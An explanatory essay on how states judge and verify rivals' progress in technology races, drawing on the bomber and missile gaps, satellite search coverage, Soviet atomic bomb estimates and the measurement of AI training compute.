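# Judging and Verifying a Rival's Progress in Strategic Technology Races, from the Atomic Bomb and the Space Race to AI

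## What has to be judged, and what can be observed

A strategic technology race is a competition between states to be first with a technology, or to have more of it, when each side expects the outcome to shift the balance of power. States raced to build the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile and to land on the moon, and many governments now describe American and Chinese work on artificial intelligence (AI) as another such race. In each case, leaders have had to decide what to build and what to negotiate without knowing how far along the other side was. Their evidence is incomplete because rivals keep secrets, and some of it is deliberately misleading.

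Misjudging a rival's progress can be expensive. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove many of the scientists who pushed for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic weapons and absorbed about 0.4 percent of US national output in 1944. Yet Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because his advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years and come too late for the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The article still grants that the scientists were right to press ahead, given how little they knew in 1942.

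### Five questions inside "who is ahead?"

Germany in 1942 had some of the world's best nuclear physicists and no decision to build a bomb, so whether it was "ahead" depended on what one was asking about. The phrase runs together at least five questions:

- **What inputs does the rival have?** Money, materials, factories and trained people.
- **What has it built?** Finished objects, whether or not they function.
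- **What has it demonstrated?** Tests that succeeded. The Soviet moon rocket reached the launch pad and never completed a successful flight.
- **What has it deployed?** Working systems in the hands of the people who would use them.
- **What does it intend?** The purpose of the programme, how fast its leaders want it to go, and what they would do with the result.

Suppose two countries, Arden and Bellmark, are each developing a long-range missile. Arden has enough alloy for 300 missiles and has assembled forty, but both of its test flights failed. Bellmark has enough alloy for sixty and has assembled fifteen. Five of its six test flights succeeded, and it has eight missiles on launchers. Arden leads in inputs and in what it has built, while Bellmark leads in what it has demonstrated and deployed. Arden's government may also want its rocket mainly for satellites. A Bellmark minister who hears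 that Arden is "ahead" could wrongly conclude that it has more missiles on launchers, when the statement is true of its alloy supply.

Each step from one answer to the next requires an extra assumption, such as that the alloy will go into missiles or that the missiles will fly, and analysts often examine the assumption less closely than the evidence. Such assumptions contributed much to the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that American agencies feared from 1957 to 1961 but that did not exist.

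Intentions are the hardest of the five to judge and have probably received the least work. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's Cold War analysis, Raymond Garthoff finds that the United States devoted virtually all of its collection and analysis effort to Soviet capabilities, while analysts often just assumed Soviet intentions. He adds that estimators rarely recognised that Soviet plans were partly a reaction to American ones. An estimate that led Washington to build more missiles could therefore change the Soviet programme it was meant to describe.

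Analysts do not even agree on what the AI race is for. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on competition to build AI that matches people across most tasks, cites a separate article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China alone. Within the collection, Sarah Kreps sees the danger mainly in the long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, whereas Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the competition is itself the problem. Karl Mueller makes the point most relevant to judging a rival's progress: leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, so a false belief can be as destabilising as a real advantage.

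### From a visible fact to a judgment

Analysts can't see most of what matters, so they work from indicators. An *indicator* is an observable fact, such as a launch pad or a chip purchase, that an analyst takes as evidence of a capability outsiders can't observe directly. Specialists in warning of attack use the word more strictly. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a manual written for American analysts in the early 1970s, defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take before hostilities, and an *indication* as information that the step is under way. The looser sense is more convenient for technology races, but Grabo's distinction is still useful because analysts who list the expected steps in advance will find it harder to fit each new fact to a story they already believe.

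*Lead time* is the interval between the first visible sign of a programme and a working capability. It is roughly how long an observer has to respond, and it is usually much shorter than the programme. Brandwein's *Interaction in Weapons R&D*, a 1966 talk that the CIA later declassified, describes the typical sequence for a Soviet weapon. Basic research appeared in scientific journals. Once the state decided to build something, design, laboratory testing and prototype construction took place out of view. For long-range missiles, the work became visible again with flight tests, three to five years after design began.

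The observer's own delays use up more of the time. According to Brandwein, the United States and the Soviet Union both started work on guidance systems for intercontinental missiles in about 1955. The United States collected no useful flight data on the Soviet system until 1959, did not understand it until 1963, and did not begin to circulate the findings outside the intelligence agencies until 1965.

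*Coverage* is the share of something's possible locations that an observer has searched. The higher it is, the more strongly a failure to find the thing suggests that it isn't there. Clark's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis* argues that a lack of information about a foreign development cannot show that it does not exist. As an Air Force intelligence officer in the early 1960s, Clark read estimates year after year that the Soviet Union was probably developing a particular type of radar for its fighters. By 1974 no such radar was known to have appeared, but the estimate was still as hard to disprove.

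Clark is right about proof, but a search that finds nothing still changes the odds. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has one hidden site, equally likely to be in any of the possible places, and that a searcher would recognise the site on seeing it. If a search of 20 percent of those places finds nothing, the probability falls only to 44 percent. At 95 percent coverage, it falls to about 5 percent. For scale, the first successful mission of Corona, an early American photographic satellite, imaged 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory in August 1960, according to *CORONA*, an account by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US spy-satellite agency. No earlier programme could realistically have covered that much, but it was still less than a fifth of the country.

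A judge can raise a *false alarm*, concluding that a rival has something it lacks, or make a *missed detection*, failing to see something the rival has. In the mid-1950s US intelligence agencies made both errors at the same time, overestimating the growth of a Soviet aircraft carrier force and underestimating the Soviet medium bomber force, as Garthoff records. These judgments appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agencies' joint written judgments, which also recorded dissents.

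Given the same evidence, an analyst who demands less proof before raising the alarm will miss fewer real advances but raise more false alarms. American estimators leaned towards alarm. According to Garthoff, they reasoned that an underestimate could mean defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. That reasoning leaves out how the rival would react to the extra preparations.

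*Monitoring* is collecting information on what a rival is doing, with or without its consent. *Verification* is using that information to judge whether a party is keeping a specific agreement. Verification therefore requires an agreed text, and it can require less information than general intelligence does. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that an intelligence agency may want to know weapon characteristics that no treaty limits. For example, a general would want to know how accurate a rival's missiles are, but checking a treaty that caps only their number doesn't require this. The last step in verification is deciding whether ambiguous activity amounts to a violation, which the Congressional Research Service describes as an essentially political decision.

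*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, radars, seismic stations and listening posts, which it uses without entering the other side's territory. *On-site inspections* are visits by inspectors from the other side or an international body, and they take place only because a treaty provides for them. States would run their satellites even without a treaty.

The phrase "national technical means" has no clear boundary. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the US-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s never define it, though they define some very minor items in meticulous detail.

 

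*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats the phrase as partly a euphemism for all of a state's sources, including secret ones.

### What each kind of source can show

**Images** show location, size, number and change over time, but they are poor at showing how a thing works. In 1960 an American U-2 spy plane took excellent photographs of a huge radar at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test site, and analysts had to work out the radar's operating frequency so that American warheads could get past it. Brandwein reports that most settled on about 1,000 megahertz, partly because American engineers were building equivalent radars at 1,000 to 2,000 megahertz.

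**Signals**, meaning intercepted communications, radar pulses and the data that missiles transmit in flight, can reveal how a system performs, but only if it transmits and someone is listening. Intercepted radar pulses provided the correction to the Sary Shagan estimate. In 1962, Soviet nuclear tests high in the atmosphere created a cloud that reflected the radar's pulses to American receivers. Their frequency was far lower than the analysts expected. Most groups accepted the correction by late 1964, but one did not, and the news took another two years to reach the weapons laboratories in any useful way.

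**Physical samples** of air, soil, water or dust can show which materials someone has handled at a site, or that a nuclear explosion has taken place. They provide little information about how many weapons exist or what their owner plans to do with them.

**Human sources** can reveal things that no sensor can detect, including early designs and leaders' intentions. Brandwein knew of no way to learn about a weapon in early development except by penetrating the rival's laboratories and design bureaus. But people lie, misremember, and often know only their own part of a programme.

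**Public documents** include scientific papers, company accounts and official speeches. Papers show what a country's researchers understand, although the same research could lead to many different weapons. If researchers suddenly stop publishing in a field, the work may have become secret, or they may just have lost interest.

**Tests of captured or purchased products** are the best way to settle arguments about performance. But they apply only to the item tested, which may be old or a weaker export version, and Brandwein noted that analysts seldom obtained a major weapon.

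Clark adds two sources that official lists leave out: the results of domestic work and the basic laws of physics. Both help an analyst see what is possible. Relying on domestic work is risky, however, because a rival may have solved the same problem differently, as the radar at Sary Shagan shows.

### How an AI model is made

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns text or other data into an answer. The answer depends on a long list of numbers, the model's *weights*. Developers use software to set the weights, a process called *training*. The software feeds the model a fragment of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the software reinforces whatever led to good results.

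All this arithmetic runs on specialised *chips* that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers install them by the thousand in *data centres*, buildings with the electricity, cooling and networking to run them together.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common approximation for the main stage is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments.

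The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about seventeen days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the running time could therefore estimate the most computation a rival could have put into training, without seeing the model.

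Chips and data centres are physical, while weights, training software and training data are files. Training occupies a data centre for a while and produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file in the example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A rival could steal a finished model by copying this file, which leaves the original in place, without owning the machines that trained it. The rival would still need chips to run the copy, and a lot of them to run it for many users.

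This difference determines which older methods still work. Estimating what share of sites has been found is useful for buildings, but much less so for a file that could be on any disk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are, though smaller ones are harder to track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that records from suppliers of specialised components could help expose hidden sites, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites.

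What outsiders can test also depends on whether the developer has released the model. A *released* model is one that customers can use, usually over the internet. Developers also publish the weights of some released models for anyone to download. An *internal* model is one that only its developer uses, and may be an unfinished version of the next product or a system the company never intends to sell. Testing a released model, like testing a purchased weapon, shows at best the minimum the developer can do.

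The five questions still apply to AI, with some adjustment. The inputs are chips, electricity, data and researchers, and the product is a set of model weights. Demonstrations take the form of test results, which call for some suspicion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the engineer Missy Cummings's argument that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake. Deployment is harder to see than it was for missiles, because a company or government can use a model internally with no outward sign except busy chips.

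### The order of the work

An analyst judging a rival usually starts with what the rival chooses to show and checks it against a count of what is visible from outside. If the weapon itself is hidden, the analyst looks at its materials and estimates how much the rival could have made from them. For a large unfinished project, the analyst forecasts when, or whether, it will work. For AI, the analyst assesses computing capacity before the models, because the hardware is easier to find and limits what a developer can train. Rivals considering an agreement have to ask which terms anyone could verify, and only then design the checks. The government decides what to do last, normally while still uncertain about several of these five judgments.

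## Public displays and satellite counts: the bomber and missile gaps

An analyst's first evidence is usually what a rival chooses to show. Between 1955 and 1959 the Soviet Union flew a formation of new bombers over Moscow, announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), put the first artificial satellite into orbit and said that it was mass-producing missiles. The missile and the satellite were real. But from these displays, and a good deal of guesswork about what lay behind them, American intelligence agencies wrongly inferred that the Soviet Union led first in bombers and then in missiles.

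### Why states show some things and hide others

Unlike a new tank, some capabilities stop working once the enemy learns about them, because they depend on a weakness that the enemy could repair, such as a flaw in its software or a noisy submarine. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) find that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability to a rival when it could replace the capability with something similar, and when it doubts that the rival can develop a countermeasure.

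The United States first hid and later revealed its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. Austin Long explains in International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that the United States guarded this ability closely in the 1960s because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the Soviets built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay near home, under protection. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of the ability, and its admirals discussed it openly before Congress. They were now confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines, and they wanted Moscow to see how expensive it would be to compete.

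States reveal weapons partly to deter rivals, since a secret weapon deters nobody. Green and Long (2017) add in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a state can sometimes show what a weapon achieves while misleading the rival about how it works, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. States also reveal weapons for prestige. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, points out that allies and neutral governments are watching too, and that they tend to side with whoever looks likely to win. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, in plain view. American ships stored their missiles inside the hull and looked weaker, though they were better by the measures that matter in battle.

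Green and Long write about states that have the capability they display. An analyst watching a display doesn't yet know whether the capability is real, and a weak state has its own reasons to stage one. A display is good evidence only to the extent that a weaker rival couldn't have staged it. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to have a large missile force or a token one. If a rival with a large force would boast of mass production 90 percent of the time, and a rival with a token force 80 percent of the time, the boast raises the probability of a large force from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

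A test flight of several thousand miles, tracked by the analyst's own radar, is much stronger evidence, because a state whose missile didn't work could hardly produce such a flight. It shows that the missile flies but reveals almost nothing about how many missiles the state has. The public release of an AI model is similarly limited evidence. Secrecy about the rest of the force doesn't indicate its size either, since a state may be hiding a large force or the lack of one.

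### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow saw ten of the new Bison bombers fly past, then nine more, then another nine. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of what followed. Air Force intelligence reasoned that a country able to put 28 Bisons in the air must have built about twice as many. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years.

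In addition to the fly-past, analysts relied on estimates of how many Bisons the Soviets could build. All the Bisons came from one factory in Moscow, and analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime reconnaissance photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its output would rise with experience as it did in American aircraft plants, and that a second factory would follow. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to destroy a list of American targets that would take about 500 bombers. Their production estimate matched that number, which made both guesses look sounder than they were.

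A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor used tail numbers to challenge the estimate. The Air Force had assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. In the attachés' photographs, the economists found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. These gaps suggested batches of five. If the factory had built batches of ten, and the attachés were equally likely to photograph any plane, the chance of seeing only the lower half of each batch would have been 1 in 32 after five planes and about 1 in 1,000 after ten. The manufacturing dates marked on the planes also left too little time for the factory to have built the missing ones.

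The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the other evidence. But if the economists were right, the factory was producing half as many bombers as the estimate required, and the second shift and second factory probably did not exist. In that case, the 28 bombers shown on Aviation Day might have been every Bison the Soviets had. Some analysts later speculated that the same planes had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this popular story. Kaplan based most of his account on interviews, so it may favour the side that won the argument.

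Sputnik ended the deadlock over bomber forecasts in late 1957. The agencies dropped the high forecasts because they now believed that the Soviet Union had decided to build missiles instead. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

### What the launches of 1957 proved

The Soviet news agency TASS announced the first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957. American analysts had their own evidence from U-2 flights. Three weeks earlier, a U-2 following a railway line through Kazakhstan had photographed the launch site at Tyuratam in the distance, and two days after the announcement another flew directly over it. On 4 October the Soviets used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) contrasts the public's surprise with the intelligence on Soviet plans that the government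 had been receiving for several years.

The 1957 displays were therefore true, and observers could check the performance they showed. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the NIEs, wrote in a February 1961 briefing note that the agencies could determine the missile's range, general configuration and type of propulsion with reasonable confidence by monitoring test flights and photographing the test range. But the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the missile was too great a threat for them to stay silent. The note is preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

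An early special estimate, in December 1957, indicated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. The "missile gap" was the difference between a forecast of the Soviet force and the published or leaked American schedule.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow were asked to assess this and similar statements. In a paper that June they accepted it as fact, although they were careful analysts and Proctor's group had seen through the bomber figures. A leader with few missiles had at least as much reason to make the claim as a leader with many. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the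 CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev had wanted to create an impression of strength and that the ICBM force was practically non-existent.

The rocket was a good space launcher but an awkward weapon. Crews couldn't store its fuel on board for long, and it needed massive launchers served by rail. NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome*, a history of the first Soviet ICBM base, adds that the pads were expensive and the missile took hours to prepare. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. American estimators didn't know this. They saw the tests continue and assumed that, because the missile had flown so well, the Soviets would soon deploy it across the country.

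### Forecasts that kept slipping

The first sign that the forecast was wrong was the small number of Soviet missile tests. By August 1958 American radar had detected only six Soviet ICBM flights. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that this couldn't be right. In his firm's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so the Soviets could not be about to deploy a hundred after six. Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing tests. The low count could also mean that the forecast was wrong, and the CIA gradually accepted this over the following months. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by the next July. When the panel met again in August 1959 there had been fifteen, and it concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate"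 pace.

NIE 11-8-59, issued in February 1960, lowered the forecast and changed its basis. It counted missiles on launchers, since missiles in storage couldn't be used in an attack, and estimated the programme the Soviets were likely to pursue. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators demanded to know why the basis had changed. Estimating what a rival could do requires fewer guesses about its plans and gives some protection against surprise, but there is almost no upper limit to the estimate. An estimate of what the rival will probably do is more useful for planning, but it is only as good as the guess about intentions. In this case the guess was bad, and the forecast for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high.

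| Estimate | Issued | Date it refers to | Main figure | Air Force figure | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 | December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles | – | 4 |
| NIE 11-8-59 | February 1960 | mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| | | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| | | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-60 | August 1960 | mid-1963 | none agreed; CIA director 400 missiles | 700 missiles | 91 |
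| NIE 11-8-61 | June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| | | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 | September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4, or 6 with the test range |
| | | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The figure of four Soviet ICBMs depends on the date and on whether the test range is included. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives this figure, and a later American estimate in the State Department's historical series limits the first Soviet ICBM to four launchers at one complex. That complex was Plesetsk, where the first pad dates to December 1959, the second went on duty in April 1960, and the last two date to July 1961, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a history of Soviet rocketry. Two pads at the Tyuratam test range could also fire the missile, so the total in mid-1960 was four only when counting the test range. By September 1961 there were four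 pads at Plesetsk and six overall, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also counts six. The difference between four and six is trivial compared with an estimate of 140.

In December 1957 the agencies expected 500 missiles by mid-1961 at the latest. Twenty-six months later they expected them in mid-1963 or after. The forecast date had moved back about as fast as time had passed, which was itself a warning. According to the CIA's history, the estimators meant to make gradual adjustments. Moving a date back a year at a time is reasonable if a programme is running late, but it will never correct the assumption that there is a large programme.

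### Searching for missiles that weren't there

In February 1960 the agencies began to pool their evidence site by site. The Air Force had kept its own closely held list of suspected launch sites, and a joint working group had to ask for it formally. Of about 95 locations, the group confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range. It rated none as probable, four as possible, twelve as undetermined and the rest as doubtful or negative. NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by an analyst who joined the follow-up group, notes that this result contradicted the National Intelligence Estimate then in force.

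Inlow and Proctor also considered what visible signs a large missile programme would leave. American contractors told them what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and Inlow estimated from this that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers and numerous factories. Nobody had seen signs of anything on that scale.

Air Force intelligence replied that the missiles were in areas the cameras had not covered. The U-2 flew only 24 missions over the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. As Day puts it, the Air Force could insist that the Soviets had large numbers of missiles as long as any territory remained unexamined. The estimators helped the Air Force's case by deciding that they could not interpret a lack of firm evidence of deployment as a lack of deployment. This rule was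 logically sound, but it meant that no observation could count against the estimate, the same problem Clark described with the Soviet fighter radar.

Only a wider search could settle the matter. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk, and U-2 flights over the country ended. In August the first successful Corona satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. Its pictures were much coarser, so the U-2 was better for measuring known sites, but Corona could search for sites that analysts had never suspected. By the summer of 1961 satellite coverage was good enough to show that many suspected places held no missiles. Satellites later watched the Soviet moon-rocket site too.

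### How analysts built the estimate of September 1961

The estimate of 21 September 1961, which the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces with deletions, cut the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Analysts started with the Tyuratam test range, where launch areas A and B had massive pads served by rail, which suited the first ICBM. Area C had a simpler pair of pads, and crews brought the missile there by road. Analysts concluded from the size of the equipment and the pattern of test firings that Area C was for a new, smaller missile. That missile wasn't ready, as new vehicles accounted for 26 of the 39 launches between January and mid-September 1961 and only about half of those 26 flights succeeded.

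Analysts then compared the test range with three ICBM complexes they had identified over the previous three months, under construction near Yurya, Yoshkar-Ola and Verkhnyaya Salda. All three had paired, road-served pads that closely resembled those at Area C, so they were presumably meant for the new missile, which the estimate projected for the second half of 1962. Without the comparison, an analyst might have counted the complexes, with perhaps eight launchers each, in the current Soviet force instead of leaving them out until the following year.

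The estimators also used the photographs to forecast the number of launchers in mid-1963. Yurya, the most advanced complex, had eight launchers, and its condition suggested that work had begun in autumn 1959 and would finish in early 1962. They inferred that a complex took about two years to build, or perhaps eighteen months with practice. The low case assumed that eight complexes would be under way by the end of 1961, which would add 64 launchers to the existing ten, for a total of about 75. The high case assumed twelve complexes and 25 existing launchers, for a total of about 125. The actual number was 91, within the forecast range. None of the earlier agreed forecasts in the table had contained the true figure. Those forecasts were based on the supposed output of missile factories, while this one used construction that analysts could count and a building time they could estimate.

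The estimate was weakest on Plesetsk, the only operational ICBM base in the country outside the test range. Analysts had suspected for years that it was an ICBM base, but their photographs were too limited to confirm it or rule it out. They guessed that it had as few as two launchers, and possibly four or more. Navy intelligence thought the evidence suggested there were no ICBMs there. A satellite confirmed the base in 1962.

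Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. Its chief argued that the first missile had been fit for deployment for more than eighteen months, that Soviet crews were still firing it, and that engineers could adapt the new road-served pads to take it. The majority agreed that the pads could be adapted, but said this would mean redesigning much of the equipment for handling and fuelling the missile. He also argued that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This again treated Khrushchev's behaviour as evidence of strength, although he would have behaved the same way if he had been bluffing.

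### How much an unfinished search can rule out

The majority had one more argument. It estimated that the agencies had good coverage of more than 50 percent of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If searchers have covered a share *c* of the possible area, and each site's location is independent of the others, the chance that all of *n* sites lie in the unsearched part is

(1 − c)ⁿ.

At 50 percent coverage, the chance of missing a single site is 50 percent. The chance of missing every site is 12.5 percent if there are three and about 3 percent if there are five.

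At eight launchers to a complex, three undiscovered complexes would hold 24, close to the top of the official range. The chance of missing all three was one in eight, which is too large to ignore, so an upper limit of 25 was reasonable. The Air Force's estimate of 50 launchers would have required about six complexes, and the chance of missing all six was 1.6 percent. The earlier forecast of 140 would have required eighteen, and the chance of missing them all was about four in a million. These figures assume that the complexes existed. The probability that they did also depends on how likely that seemed before the search.

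All this assumes that the chance of missing one site is independent of the chance of missing another, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Military planners may put bases along the same railway or in the same region, so that a search which misses one also misses its neighbours. If all five sites are in one place, the chance of missing them all is 50 percent instead of 3 percent. The rival can also choose to build where it thinks no one has looked. Moscow protested about the U-2 flights, so it knew at least roughly where some of them had been and could have put its bases elsewhere.

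Calling some areas "most likely" also assumes that analysts knew where to expect bases. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes in the September estimate, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were in places that nobody had suspected. Both may still have been within the broad regions that analysts thought suitable, but they show that analysts had only a rough idea of the likely locations. If 40 percent of bases were outside the favoured areas and nobody had searched there, covering half the favoured areas would give only a 30 percent chance of covering any given site, and the chance of missing all five would rise to 17 percent. An analyst may also look at a site and fail to recognise it, as happened for a time with Plesetsk.

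One way to check a search that finds little is to see whether it finds comparable things elsewhere. In the western Soviet Union, analysts firmly identified about 50 fixed sites, with some 200 pads, for missiles with ranges of 700 to 1,100 nautical miles, although the Soviets had screened many of the sites in woodland. The photographs did not change the estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, but they made it much firmer and corrected the belief that these missiles belonged to mobile units. Because the agencies could find and recognise these smaller sites, their failure to find many large ICBM complexes was more convincing.

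### Interests and assumptions

Air Force intelligence gave the highest figures, and a large Soviet missile force was the best argument for a large American one. Kaplan emphasizes this motive, which probably had some effect. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a motive to give low figures, and theirs were the lowest and the closest to the truth. Judging the estimates by each service's interests would therefore have meant rejecting the most accurate ones. Other agencies did discount them, partly because the motive was so obvious and partly because they distrusted the head of Navy intelligence, who for years had refused to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

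Self-interest also does not explain most of the error. The Air Force's estimate of 185 launchers for mid-1961 fell inside the general range of 140 to 200, and the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was wrong by almost as much. The agencies shared an assumption that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely, because it worked and because ICBMs seemed so valuable to Soviet strategy. Self-interest probably explains more of the disagreement between agencies about later dates, such as mid-1963, for which the Air Force estimated 640 launchers and the main text gave 350 to 450.

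British analysts had raw intelligence very similar, perhaps identical, to the Americans' and estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately. However, they did relatively poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles for most of the period. The different results came from different assumptions, together with a degree of conservatism in both countries' agencies. A better British method should have worked for the shorter-range missiles too, so the success with ICBMs may be partly due to assumptions that happened to fit that programme.

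The assumptions behind the estimates were hard to see by the time the numbers reached other people. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the NIEs after 1958 and saw only the Air Force's figures. They tested their conclusions about American vulnerability by assuming the Soviets had 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this was cautious. They didn't know that some agencies were forecasting 50. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that people can stress the highest or lowest number in an estimate's range for political reasons. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and Day shows that Dulles had briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, though the evidence was still disputed.

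Eisenhower dealt with the uncertainty by checking how an earlier alarm had turned out, which required no new intelligence. When critics began to talk of a missile gap in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates, talked to intelligence officers, and found that the estimates had assumed a second Bison factory that was never built and production rates that proved wrong. After hearing this, Eisenhower felt secure in resisting the alarm over missiles.

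## Reasoning from materials: the Soviet and Chinese atomic bombs

A country can build an atomic bomb almost entirely indoors, whereas a missile eventually has to stand on a launch pad, where it can be photographed. The explosion may be the first thing outsiders can be sure of. American analysts of the late 1940s had neither satellites nor the U-2, so they tried to judge Soviet progress from the materials a bomb requires. They did the same with China in the early 1960s, when they also had photographs of some of the factories. Both countries tested a bomb earlier than the analysts had thought likely.

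### From a material to a forecast

The explosive in an atomic bomb is either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, and separating it takes a huge plant and a lot of electricity. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium sits in a working reactor, and chemists then extract it. Such a reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down so that the chain reaction continues. In the 1940s the options were very pure graphite and heavy water.

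To reason from materials, an analyst picks an input that the programme can't do without and that has few other uses, estimates the quantity, and calculates how much it would produce. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the estimates of the Soviet programme, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that American analysts in 1949 assumed a ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. On that assumption, two large reactors using 500 tons of uranium a year would make 100 to 200 kilograms of plutonium.

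An analyst can estimate the quantity of material from supply, by adding up mine output, stocks and imports. The total sets a ceiling on the rival's output only if the analyst knows about every source. The analyst can also estimate it from use, for instance from purchases of a chemical the rival needs to process uranium. Purchases are evidence of activity, but the rival may be ordering more than it can use or buying for another purpose. In the Soviet case, analysts had both kinds of evidence, and the two conflicted.

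US intelligence forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb hardly changed for three years. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from the CIA's predecessor in 1946 to the week of the first Soviet test.

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | – | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | – |
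| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | none given; doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. The test came about ten months before the estimate's earliest date and nearly four years before its most probable one. Two more years of analysis had made the forecast worse, since the earliest date given in June 1947 was only four months too late.

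### Ore and calcium

Analysts started their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply with geology. Prewar surveys showed no rich uranium ore in the Soviet Union. The best ore in Western hands was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. An Anglo-American trust took control of foreign sources, and from April 1946 the United States restricted exports of useful equipment such as vacuum pumps. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves.

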